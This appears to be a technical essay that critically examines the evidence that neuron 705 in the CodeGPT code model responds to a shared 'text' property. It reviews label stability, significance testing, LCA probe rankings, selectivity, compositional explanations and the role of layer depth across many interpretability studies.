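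Some links did hold across datasets. For 1.9 per cent of the neuron-word pairs that the researchers tested, in all four datasets, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. They found these links by dividing the whole range of activations into five bands, not by looking only at the highest activations.

This evidence is about sentences in an English model from 2018, and token vectors in a code model may behave differently. But neuron 705 is the same kind of unit, and its list has the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues could have compared lists from their training and test code, which came from different fields, but they published only one list per neuron.

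### Measuring the stability of a label

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a way to measure how much a neuron's label depends on the sample. They treat labelling as a search for the candidate concept c that best matches the neuron's activations f on a dataset D:

ĉ = argmax sim(f, c; D)

Here sim is a similarity score, such as accuracy. To test stability, they draw K new datasets from D with replacement, each as large as the original, and repeat the search on every one. The estimated probability of a label is the share of runs in which it wins:

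P(c) = (1/K) × (number of runs with ĉ = c)

They tried this on image classifiers with two existing labelling methods, NetDissect and CLIP-Dissect. With NetDissect, the leading label came first in 91 per cent of runs on average for one network but only 28 per cent for another. With CLIP-Dissect, the averages ranged from 51 to 67 per cent. Many neurons therefore get a different label in a large share of runs, even when every resample comes from the same set of images.

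The paper also builds a set S of labels by adding the most frequent ones until the set covers, say, 95 of 100 runs. If p is the error probability of a single run and k(S) is the number of runs that S covers, the probability that S contains the right label c* has a lower bound:

P(c* ∈ S) ≥ Σ (K choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to K − k(S) − 1

With K = 100 and k(S) = 95, the bound is the probability of at most four wrong runs. It is about 95 per cent if p is 2 per cent, but only 44 per cent if p is 5 per cent. (The proof in the appendix ends with p and 1 − p swapped, which would make the bound almost worthless for a reliable method.)

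The bound holds only if the right label is among the candidates and beats every other label by a fixed margin. It also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse one dataset. Under this formula, resampling more often could bring the guarantee close to certainty without any new data. The observed shares are probably more useful than the guarantee.

For neuron 705, the candidates would have to include "text", since a search among the four token classes could only return one of them. It would also be better to track the strength of the link between activation and label than to check whether the exact list comes back. A token that occurs once in a large dataset appears in about 63 per cent of resamples, so five such tokens would all appear in only about 10 per cent, however consistent the neuron is.

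Yan and colleagues also derive error margins that show how little five words can establish. Suppose that someone takes n random tokens on which the neuron is active and counts the share that belong to a class. With probability 1 − δ, the true share lies within

r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one. At a confidence of 95 per cent, r is 0.61 for five tokens and 0.06 for 500. A top-token list is worse than a random sample of five, because it contains only the most extreme cases.

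But resampling can't detect the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. Resamples of the Quora questions would probably have kept producing the song label for neuron 221, because they all contain the same kind of sentence. Testing for that requires code from a different source.

### Testing whether the link is stronger than chance

A significance test asks a different question: whether a neuron's link to a concept is stronger than one would expect if the two were unrelated. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, start from mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about a label. For a neuron and a concept, they calculate p_tail, the fraction of all neurons that have at least as much mutual information with that concept. Two scores follow:

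surprisal = −ln(p_tail)

selectivity = surprisal for this concept / sum of surprisals for all C concepts

If neurons and concepts were unrelated, a selectivity of at least s would occur with probability (1 − s)^(C − 1). The combined p-value for N neurons is the smaller of p_tail and this probability, multiplied by 2NC to correct for the number of tests and capped at 1.

Knauer and Rodner applied the test to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, using hospital emergency records with diagnostic codes as the concepts. They chose the neuron-concept pair with the best combination of scores in each of four tasks, and two of the four pairs were significant. In the clearest pair, a neuron linked to congenital malformations had a selectivity of 0.73 and a p-value of 0.000002. A neuron linked to transport accidents had a selectivity of 0.53 and a p-value of 0.89.

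In this form, the test would not work for a text neuron. Since p_tail can't fall below 1/N, multiplying it by 2NC gives at least 2C, and the result depends entirely on selectivity. With four classes and 9,984 neurons, a significant result at the 5 per cent level would require a selectivity above 0.99. A neuron linked equally to names, keywords and strings would have a selectivity of at most 0.33 for each. The test detects neurons devoted to one concept, so it could find a text neuron only if "text" were itself treated as a concept.

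A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), used diagnostic codes at three levels, from broad categories to specific conditions. It linked one neuron in layer 22 to circulatory diseases as a whole, and the input features most closely related to that neuron's activation included hypertension and irregular heartbeat. A test of 705 could similarly include "text" as a broader concept above NAME, KEYWORD and STRING.

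The follow-up also replaced the theoretical p-values, which assume independent scores, with a permutation test. The test shuffles the labels among the samples many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a score at least as high as the real one. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons passed after correction for multiple tests. For code, shuffling labels among distinct words would be safer than shuffling them among tokens, because repeated occurrences of `except` are not independent observations.

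Shuffled labels may still set the bar too low. A probe can read the token class from CodeGPT's vectors, so many arbitrary directions in the same space are probably linked to class as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests several other baselines, including random rotations of the vectors. For 705, one would compare its score with the scores of the same coordinate after B random rotations. If m of them score at least as high, then

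p = (m + 1) / (B + 1)

Comparing neurons with rotations seems more informative than using shuffled labels alone, because random directions did as well as neurons in BERT. With 19 rotations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Neuron 705 has already been singled out, so testing only this neuron on new code would need no correction for the other 9,983.

Someone could also test whether neurons that cover several classes are more common than chance predicts. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) uses the hypergeometric distribution to test whether a concept's top neurons for audio overlap with its top neurons for text. For token classes, two independent sets of 50 neurons out of 9,984 would share 0.25 neurons on average, and three sets would share 0.001. A much larger overlap would rule out coincidence, but coordinates that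 are large for almost every token could also cause it.

### Two stable properties can pass as one

If neuron 705 passed all these tests on new code, its link to word-like tokens would be repeatable and stronger than that of most random directions. This would rule out noise for practical purposes and make an arbitrary choice of axes a less likely explanation, but it would not establish that the neuron responds to a single property.

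One neuron might be active for anything that looks like a word, while another responds to two unrelated features, one common among names and strings and the other among keywords. The second neuron's features are fixed parts of the trained model, so in new code from similar programs they would recur in similar proportions and produce the same mixture of classes. If the two neurons had the same distribution of activations within each class, every test based on class labels would give the same result for both, and more data would make that result more precise without distinguishing them.

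Narrower labels could help. If the second neuron responds only to error-handling keywords, a label for those keywords would fit better than KEYWORD. But a researcher would have to think of that label and add it to the candidates, and the two features might not have obvious names.

A switch neuron for numbers would also pass the tests. Mutual information is the same for a label and its opposite, and because the dataset has only four classes, "text" and "not a number" apply to exactly the same tokens.

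## What does a probe's ranking say about a neuron?

Sharma and colleagues ranked the neurons with LCA, and neuron 705 had to rank high before anyone looked at its top words. LCA draws on thousands of labelled tokens instead of five, so a high rank might be separate evidence that 705 has something to do with token classes, depending on what LCA measures.

### How LCA ranks neurons

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) introduced the four-step method for recurrent networks, an older architecture than the transformer.

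1. Run labelled text through the model and record the vector z for each token. For CodeGPT, z has 9,984 entries, one for each neuron.
2. Train a linear probe that has one list of weights, w(c), for each class c. The probability it gives to class c is P(c | z) = exp(w(c) · z) / Σ exp(w(k) · z), where the sum runs over all classes k.
3. Choose the weights that minimise −Σ log P(correct class | z) + λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw². The first term penalises wrong predictions and the other two penalise large weights.
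4. For each class, sort the neurons by the absolute value of their weight. Keep the top ones until together they hold a chosen share of the total.

Dalvi and colleagues build a single ranking for all classes by starting with a small share, pooling the neurons selected for each class, and gradually raising the share. Neurons that enter the pool earlier rank higher.

The two penalties together are called an elastic net. The λ₁ term (the L1 penalty) pushes many weights to exactly zero, which favours a few specialised neurons. The λ₂ term (the L2 penalty) spreads weight over groups of correlated neurons. Dalvi and colleagues set both constants to 10⁻⁵ after trying a grid of values on English parts of speech, where this setting reduced the probe's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues used the same values for code. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language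 Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues had already replaced the manual choice, which they found "cumbersome and error-prone", with an automatic search.

The weight a probe gives a neuron also depends on the neuron's scale. If all the neuron's values were ten times larger, the probe could make the same predictions with a tenth of the weight, and the neuron would drop in the ranking. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, note that the variance of neurons differs greatly between layers, and recommend rescaling every neuron to the same mean and variance before training the probe. The 2023 paper on code models doesn't mention this step in its description of the probe.

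### A shared response and a switch can tie

Suppose that a dataset has three equally common classes: NAME, KEYWORD and NUMBER. Within each class, a neuron's values follow a normal distribution with its own mean μ(c) and the same variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives

log P(c | z) = μ(c) z / σ² − μ(c)² / 2σ² + a term that is the same for every class

The ideal weight for a class is the coefficient of z, μ(c)/σ², which is the neuron's mean for that class divided by the variance. If the variance is 1, the weights equal the means.

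| | NAME | KEYWORD | NUMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, mean and weight | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Neuron A, absolute weight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron B, mean and weight | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Neuron B, absolute weight | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron A responds equally to names and keywords, so it might track something they share. Neuron B is positive for one and negative for the other, much like CodeBERT's neuron 0:47, which is positive for numbers and negative for identifiers. But LCA sorts by absolute weight, so A and B tie in the rankings for both NAME and KEYWORD. A search for shared properties that collects neurons ranking highly for both classes would therefore include both kinds.

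Publishing the signs of the weights would separate A from B, but it wouldn't settle what A is, because A's largest weight in magnitude is the one for NUMBER. With four classes, the imbalance grows. A neuron that responds equally to names, keywords and strings, but not to numbers, would have weights of 1, 1, 1 and −3. If 705 is a clean text neuron, LCA should therefore have ranked it highest for NUMBER, a class that isn't in its list. It would be useful to know which class LCA picked 705 for, but the paper omits this detail.

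The predictions also don't fully determine the weights. Adding the same amount to a neuron's weight for every class changes no prediction, so neuron A could have weights of 0, 0 and −3 instead of the table's 1, 1 and −2. The L2 penalty is lower for the table's weights, whose squares add up to 6 instead of 9, but the L1 penalty is lower for the alternative, whose absolute values add up to 3 instead of 4. With a strong enough L1 penalty, A would drop out of the rankings for NAME and KEYWORD even though it responds to both.

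A worse problem is that a probe can give a large weight to a neuron that carries no information about the class on its own. This can happen when neurons vary together within a class, which the example has ignored so far. Suppose there are two classes, and neurons X and Y each have a variance of 1 in both. X has a mean of 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, while Y has a mean of 0 for both. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, the ideal weights for the first class are 2.78 for X and −2.22 for Y. Y gets a large weight because subtracting it removes some of the noise in X.

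So a neuron can rank highly for a class without responding to it, and its top words would then come from any class. This could easily happen in a hidden state. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer below, so the same coordinate in neighbouring layers should be strongly correlated. Neuron 705 might rank highly because the probe uses it to cancel noise in this way, and we would then expect its top words to be mixed.

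### Ranking without a probe

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, propose a simpler ranking that they call "probeless". For each neuron, they calculate the mean activation q(c) for every class and add up the differences between classes:

r = Σ |q(c) − q(k)|, summed over all pairs of classes c and k

Neuron A scores 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 and neuron B scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Neuron Y scores 0, so the probeless ranking avoids the noise-cancelling problem.

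The score measures how far apart the class means are, so A's lead over B isn't due to A responding to two classes alike. A neuron that responds only to names, with means of 2, −1 and −1, also scores 6, and reversing the sign of every mean leaves the score unchanged. The score also depends on scale, in the opposite direction to LCA. A neuron whose values are ten times larger gets ten times the score, which would favour the few very large coordinates that transformers tend to have.

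Sharma and colleagues used the probeless ranking to check their LCA results and found that it allowed a similar reduction in the number of neurons. They don't report whether the two methods pick the same neurons or where neuron 705 falls in the probeless ranking.

### What selectivity guards against

A probe may also do well by memorising the training words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by assigning a random label to each distinct word, keeping that label wherever the word occurs, and training the same kind of probe on the random labels. Because these labels have nothing to do with language, the probe can beat guessing only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

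For CodeBERT and the Python tokens, Sharma and colleagues report these figures:

| Dataset | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 classes, before filtering | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 4 classes, after filtering | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because the probe could also reproduce 77 per cent of random labels. After filtering, accuracy on these labels fell to about chance level for four classes.

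That fall was almost guaranteed. The authors had removed every token that occurred in both the training and the test data, so the training data couldn't reveal a test word's random label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticise control tasks on similar grounds, arguing that the best model for such a task memorises the labels of words it has seen and predicts the most frequent label for any other word. The accuracy of 0.91 is more informative, because the probe had never seen any of the test words. CodeBERT's vectors must therefore carry information about token class that goes beyond individual words.

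Filtering the data also helps with neuron rankings. A probe that has memorised `except` may give a large weight to any neuron with an unusual value for that word, and filtering makes this less likely.

Selectivity cannot show whether individual neurons are mixed, however, because it describes a probe and the whole set of neurons the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation, meaning the whole vector, really encodes the property. If a 45-degree rotation makes a STRING neuron and a KEYWORD neuron both respond to both classes, a linear probe can compensate by rotating its weights. Apart from a small effect of the L1 penalty, its accuracy on the real and random labels stays the same, and so does its selectivity.

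Measuring selectivity on fewer neurons doesn't remove this limit. In BERT, Durrani and colleagues found that selectivity for parts of speech rose from 14 points with all 9,984 neurons to 32 points with the 400 that LCA ranked highest, while accuracy hardly changed. A smaller set gives the probe less room to memorise. But even a single neuron that separates words from numbers would be selective whether it tracked one property of words or three.

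### Good probes with bad rankings

Researchers often check a ranking by training a new probe on the top neurons alone. Sharma and colleagues did this and found that nine neurons were enough for CodeGPT. Antverg and Belinkov argue that such a result doesn't separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe.

They tested this on a multilingual version of BERT, with 13 grammatical attributes (such as tense and gender) in nine languages and three layers, for a total of 156 combinations. They compared LCA, the probeless method and a third method whose probe assumes that every neuron follows a normal distribution. They used each ranking in order and in reverse, added a random ranking, and tested every ranking with both kinds of probe.

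In almost half of the combinations, good rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, as one would hope. In the others, one probe was so much better than its rival that it won even when it used random or reversed rankings and the rival used its own best neurons. The stronger probe was sometimes the linear one and sometimes the normal-distribution one, which succeeded partly by memorising words.

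High accuracy with a few selected neurons is weak evidence for a ranking unless the same probe does worse with random neurons. Sharma and colleagues describe two baselines, a probe on all neurons and the probeless ranking, but no random selection. They do cite this pitfall among the threats to the validity of their results.

The rankings still have some value. Antverg and Belinkov usually found that top-ranked neurons did better than random ones when the probe was held fixed. Durrani and colleagues kept a fifth of BERT's neurons and set the rest to zero. On parts of speech, the probe was 90 per cent accurate with the top fifth, 28 per cent with a random fifth and 17 per cent with the bottom fifth. On a harder task, where the probe had to assign each word a detailed grammatical category, it was 75 per cent accurate with the top fifth and 71 per cent with a random fifth.

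But a fifth of BERT's neurons is about 2,000, and LCA was less successful with small sets. Antverg and Belinkov found that the linear probe was more accurate with a few neurons chosen by the normal-distribution method than with the same number from its own ranking. LCA's results with large sets therefore may not support a claim about a single neuron, such as neuron 705.

There is also a specific reason to doubt the ranking for CodeGPT. The probe trained on all 9,984 neurons was only 83.58 per cent accurate, the lowest of the four models. The authors also grouped neurons with similar activations and kept one at random from each group. A probe trained on the remaining 644 neurons reached 98.80 per cent. The full probe included the same 644 neurons and could have given all the others a weight of zero. Since it did 15 points worse, its weights must have been far from the best available. Presumably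 these are the weights that singled out 705, because the nine neurons of the smallest set all come from layers 0 and 1.

The other pitfall Antverg and Belinkov identify is that a probe can detect information whether or not the model uses it. To test whether the model does, they shifted the top-ranked neurons from their mean for one grammatical value towards their mean for another, and counted how often the model then predicted the same word in the other form. For Spanish gender, this worked for 33 to 37 per cent of words with the probeless ranking and 26 to 29 per cent with LCA. The probeless ranking also needed no more neurons than LCA in any of the three layers, and fewer than half as many in the last one (60 against 130). The neurons most useful to a probe are evidently not always the ones that most affect the model's predictions.

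### Would another run pick the same neurons?

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested another group of probe-selected neurons with checks that nobody has applied to text neurons. They re-examined a claim that a few MLP neurons indicate when a language model is giving a false answer. They asked two Google Gemma models, each with about four billion parameters, every question ten times and kept only the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. Then they trained a probe with an L1 penalty on 348,160 neurons, and it gave a non-zero weight to ten or fewer of them.

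These neurons did predict false answers, very well on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and only a little better than chance on general web questions (NQ-Open). The checks on one of the models, Gemma 3 4B, gave these results:

| Questions | Neurons selected | With a correlated partner | Overlap between resamples | Also selected with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
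| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

A correlated partner is a neuron that the probe did not select even though its correlation with a selected neuron was above 0.7 in absolute value. Of the 22 neurons, 19 had one. The overlap between resamples is the number of neurons in both of two selections divided by the number in either, averaged over five resampled training sets. Cavus and colleagues suggest a minimum overlap of 0.7 for a stable selection, though they call their thresholds empirical guidelines. The last column shows how many of the neurons would still have ranked at the top if the probe had used an L2 penalty instead.

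They also compared the selected neurons with random ones from the same layers. On TriviaQA, switching off nine selected neurons reduced the share of correct answers from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while switching off random neurons reduced it to 48.2 per cent. The paper describes the first result as an effect beyond the random baseline, but the drop from random neurons was more than half as large.

The reported significance test compares intervening on the selected neurons with no intervention, not with intervening on random neurons. In the other model, MedGemma, switching off seven selected neurons on BioASQ lowered the share from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent, while switching off random neurons raised it to 50.4 per cent.

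Cavus and colleagues conclude that the predictive neurons a probe finds may not be the only ones. This should be less of a problem for LCA than for their probe, because LCA's L2 penalty spreads weight over correlated neurons instead of picking one arbitrarily. However, CodeGPT's neurons are highly redundant. Its 644 groups contain 15 or 16 neurons on average, and grouping reduced no other model in the Python study as much. Neurons with an average correlation of only about 0.3 could be grouped together, so the grouping doesn't prove that neuron 705 is strongly correlated with another neuron. But it makes this likely enough that 705's rank needs the same checks.

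### Describing a neuron with a logical formula

LCA starts from a class and looks for neurons. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, start from a neuron and look for a description, which may combine several labels with AND, OR and NOT. They first mark the inputs on which the neuron is active, and then score each formula by its overlap with them:

IoU = inputs that are active and fit the formula / inputs that are active or fit the formula

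The search begins with single labels. At each step it extends the ten best formulas by one label and keeps the ten best results.

They applied this to an image classifier, using 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A ten-label formula covering tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluding football fields, scored 0.17. Across all neurons, the average score rose from 0.059 to 0.099.

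Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 random neurons and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69 per cent responded to a meaningful combination and 31 per cent to at least some unrelated things. The meaningful group included 28 neurons whose labels had no obvious connection. One had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the images showed that it responded to vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label.

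This neuron is the best precedent for reading 705 as a text neuron. Of the neurons with a puzzling formula, counting the 28 and the roughly 40 judged to be mixed, about four in ten turned out to have a shared property. That figure is only a rough guide for a hidden-state neuron in a code model. It also rests on human judgement, and annotators have found patterns in random directions in BERT too.

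The shared property may also be what the inputs predict. Mu and Andreas studied a second model, which judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and found a neuron in it that responded to "eating", "sitting" and "sleeping". Verbs like these often occurred in contradictory sentence pairs in the training data.

For a clean text neuron, the best formula would be "NAME OR KEYWORD OR STRING", which only repeats the observation that made the neuron puzzling. "NOT NUMBER" and "text" cover the same tokens and so get the same score. We therefore can't use the score to tell whether the neuron responds to a shared property, acts as a switch, or has three unrelated responses.

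Four classes allow only 14 combinations that are neither empty nor complete, and anyone could check them all. A better search therefore wouldn't help, although *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the step-by-step search can miss the best formula. Looking at more of the neuron's activation range would help more. Mu and Andreas counted only the top 0.5 per cent of activations in the image model as active. In the Python training set that would be 100 tokens, against about 15,000 names, keywords and strings, so even a perfect text neuron would score 0.0067 for the three-class formula and 0.0066 for NAME alone. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead fit formulas to several ranges of activation, which could reveal a switch if NUMBER appeared in the lowest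 range.

A formula needs labels that cut across the classes to do more than restate them. "Ordinary English word" would cover `except` and `'severity'` but not `np` or `'wb'`, so its score could differ from the three-class formula's. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that a property without a label can never appear in an explanation. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reduces the annotation work by having a model annotate the data, so users can add labels as they go.

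## Do neurons in higher layers carry more general properties?

Neither five top words nor a probe's ranking can establish what neuron 705 responds to. Sharma and colleagues also considered its layer. They found a text neuron plausible in layer 7 because higher layers "presumably contain higher level patterns", citing two 2019 studies of BERT. If they are right, a neuron in a higher layer is more likely to respond to an abstract shared property, even before anyone looks at its top words.

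### Two meanings of "general"

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained probes on BERT's layers to find where different kinds of linguistic information become available. Parts of speech came first, then sentence structure, then relations such as which expressions refer to the same person. In *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019), Hao and colleagues found that training the model further for a particular task changed its lower layers less than its higher ones, and concluded that lower layers learn representations that transfer better between tasks.

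A property can be "general" because it is abstract, which suggests a higher layer, or because it applies widely, which suggests a lower one. Sharma and colleagues have used both meanings. In 2023 they cited the two studies for the claim that higher layers hold higher-level patterns. In the 2024 version they cited the same studies for the claim that lower layers learn more general features and higher layers more task-specific ones. A text neuron would be general mainly because its property applies to several classes, so the 2024 claim would place it low in the network.

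The order that Tenney and colleagues found gives no reason to favour layer 7 either. A model can classify `except` as a word and `200` as a number without using any other token. If simple properties of single tokens become available first, this one should already be available at the embedding step, though higher layers could preserve it.

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) later re-examined the evidence for this order and found no conclusive support for a clean separation by layer. Even a clean separation would only describe whole layers, while the argument about neuron 705 needs evidence about individual neurons.

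### Shared neurons in Arabic models

Two studies of Arabic models are the closest to the work on code, because they used the same toolkit, ranking method (LCA) and kind of neuron. In *Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models*, Abdelali, Durrani and colleagues (2022) worked layer by layer through a model called CAMeLBERT, ranking neurons for each part of speech and then measuring how much the top neurons for different parts of speech overlapped. Later that year, they repeated the analysis on a model called QARiB in *Post-hoc analysis of Arabic transformer models*.

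| Model | Most overlap | Less overlap | Determiners and nouns | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMeLBERT | lowest and last layers | middle layers | over 47% | the two often occur together |
| QARiB | embedding layer | higher layers | about 54% | Arabic joins them into one word |

In CAMeLBERT, determiners and verbs shared many top neurons at layer 0, where a token's vector contains no information about its context. The overlap fell substantially once context was available and rose again only in the last few layers. Abdelali and colleagues suggest that the training objective may encourage less specialised neurons near the output, but they didn't test this. The rise may be specific to CAMeLBERT, since they report less sharing in QARiB's higher layers.

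The figure for determiners and nouns is high because the Arabic definite article is a prefix, so one written word often contains both a determiner and a noun. A neuron that ranks highly for both need not track any abstract property. Roughly the same thing can happen in code, where the name `severity` and the string `'severity'` contain the same letters and a tokenizer may produce the same piece for both. Some neurons could rank highly for both NAME and STRING at layer 0 for this reason alone.

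The number of neurons selected from each layer may partly explain how overlap varies across layers. If LCA picked n of a layer's 768 neurons at random for each of two classes, the two selections would overlap by n/768 on average. In the QARiB study, the middle layers contributed fewer than 20 neurons for most parts of speech, so chance would produce an overlap of at most 2.6 per cent. For a layer that contributed 100 neurons, it would produce 13 per cent. The embedding and last layers usually contributed the most neurons, so they would show more overlap even if those neurons had no particular relationship to the classes. Chance could therefore explain a mild dip in the middle layers, but not an overlap of 54 per cent.

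LCA also doesn't distinguish a neuron that responds alike to two classes from one that switches between them, so some of the "shared" neurons may be switches. The Arabic models are encoders trained on ordinary language, so they are an imperfect guide to CodeGPT. Still, these studies found little sharing in the middle of the network, where layer 7 of 12 sits. If CodeGPT is similar, a neuron in that layer is less likely to serve several classes, whatever the reason for the sharing.

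### From word combinations to whole contexts

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) provide better support for the depth argument in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained sparse probes, each limited to a few neurons or even one, on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models. These models generate text, as CodeGPT does, and range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes covered more than 100 features, from parts of speech to the programming language of a file.

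In the early layers, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security". A neuron counted as a match only if it stayed inactive when either word appeared with a different word. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But when the researchers ran much more text through the model, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated word combinations.

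The model can still recognise "social security" by combining such neurons. The group found three in the same layer that all respond to the phrase but have few other triggers in common. Each may respond more strongly to something else, but their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. This works because only one two-word combination can end at a given token, so the features never occur together.

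A top-token list can reveal little about what a neuron responds to, as one of these early neurons shows. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model responded to many unrelated phrases in a sample of 300 million tokens, but in a sample of 10 billion, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only that list would probably have concluded that the neuron detects a German word fragment.

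Gurnee and colleagues also compared the neurons' weights and found large input weights combined with strongly negative biases mostly in the first quarter of the layers. In toy models, this combination goes together with superposition.

In the middle layers, the researchers found "context neurons", which are active on most tokens of a passage if the passage is of a certain kind. One neuron in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model responds to the keyword `return` in Go code but not in other programming languages. Others respond to French text or to patent documents. To test what such neurons do, the researchers fixed a single neuron at zero for every token and measured how much worse the model predicted text. This raised the average loss on French passages by 8 per cent in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest, which has about 524,000.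 The loss on other kinds of text was nearly unchanged.

A context neuron responds to several token classes because of one shared property. The Go neuron, for example, should respond to names, keywords and strings as long as they occur in Go code. Neuron 705 could be similar. Its five words might all come from one kind of program, such as code that processes uploaded images. If they do, the shared property belongs to the context rather than the words, and "text neuron" is the wrong name. The published list leaves out the surrounding code that would show this.

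The researchers are cautious about calling even their best examples monosemantic. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, and any random sample could miss a very rare second feature. They also found neurons that each respond to several grammatical categories. In the largest model, neuron 8915 in layer 8 responds to passive verbs, to the adpositions next to them and to some past participles that modify nouns. These tokens belong to different classes but play related parts in a sentence. The model has 32 layers, so this neuron is only about a quarter of the way up.

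Sharma and colleagues cite the sparse-probing study to support their reading of neuron 5:305 in CodeGPT-Java. The study supports it less than it seems to, because it examined MLP neurons and theirs are hidden-state neurons. A context neuron in the MLP of layer 7 would usually spread its output over many coordinates of the hidden state, and neuron 705 might receive only a small part of it.

### Sharing in code models

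The most detailed map of shared neurons in a code model gives little evidence that they occur only in higher layers. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured how strongly each of the 147,456 MLP neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a 24-layer model, responds to 169 Python constructs, including keywords, larger pieces of grammar and built-in names such as `len`. For each construct, he compared prompts that contained it with prompts in which the same token played another role, such as `for` inside a comment. The construct's carriers are the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest difference in response, relative to their normal variation.

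The method selects 5 per cent of the neurons as carriers for each of 169 constructs, so the average neuron is a carrier for about eight constructs and some sharing is inevitable. But the sharing is uneven. Carriers for the `for` loop are up to five times as common as average among the neurons that are carriers for the most constructs, and they occur in all 24 layers.

Wilam also found that constructs share carriers mostly within categories such as exceptions, types or functions. Whether a construct is a statement or an expression made no clear difference. The pairs that share most across categories are a keyword and a function that does the same job, such as `del` and `delattr` or `global` and `globals`. These would be KEYWORD and NAME tokens in the 2023 study's scheme. This is probably the best evidence from code that a shared purpose can link neurons across token classes, but the paired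 words also begin with the same letters. Wilam's method subtracts a token's response in its other roles, which should remove some of the effect of spelling, though perhaps not all.

Assigning a property to a layer from this map is risky, because leaving out the last layer changed which layer had the largest response for 41 per cent of the constructs. Wilam therefore compares constructs across all neurons at once instead of layer by layer.

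Studies of programming languages provide less direct evidence, because they examine properties shared by languages such as Java and Python rather than by token classes such as names and keywords. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, by Kargaran and colleagues, reports that language-specific neurons are concentrated in the bottom layers, while those exclusive to a single programming language tend to be near the top. Judged by exclusivity, the more specialised neurons are at the top. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* identifies "concept layers" that represent what languages have in common. A layer can represent a shared concept without any single neuron in it doing so, so even if neuron 705 were in a concept layer, that would not be evidence that it is a text neuron.

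### What the layer number means for neuron 705

Depth means less for a hidden-state neuron than for an MLP neuron. An MLP neuron in layer 7 computes its value there. A hidden-state neuron's value after layer 7 is a running total:

x₇ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (a₇ + m₇)

Here x₀ is the value of coordinate 705 after the embedding step, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the amounts that layer i's attention and feed-forward blocks add to it. The pattern in the top five words could come from any of these terms. If neuron 0:705 already has a similar list, the layer reflects only where the probe happened to put its weight. Anyone with the model could check this with little compute by listing the top words for coordinate 705 at the embedding step and after each of the twelve layers.

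CodeGPT's layers may also differ too little to support the argument. Sharma and colleagues compared layers with centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. On the Java tokens, layers 3 to 11 were highly similar in both CodeGPT models. The method ignores rotations, so it can't show that individual coordinates behave alike. But if layer 7 arranges tokens much as layer 3 does, its higher position is a poor reason to expect more abstract properties there.

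Nine neurons from layers 0 and 1 were enough to identify Python token classes in CodeGPT. This shows that token class is available early, but it doesn't show that the information disappears in later layers. The search for a small set always starts at layer 0 and adds layers upwards, so it could never have returned a set from layers 5 to 8 alone.

Layer 0 was enough for three of the seven models, including the Python version of CodeGPT, while the search kept all the layers of CodeGPT-Java. This is weak evidence that the Java model needs its higher layers to recognise token classes, because probe scores vary so much that the choice of layers could easily be an accident. Three probes trained on the same 9,984 neurons of that model scored 82.70, 85.44 and 86.67 per cent.

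The published top-token lists are only illustrations, but they give no reason to think that mixed neurons are typical of higher layers. The seven lists with more than one token class come from layers 0, 1, 5, 5, 7, 8 and 12, and the two with only one class come from layers 0 and 5.

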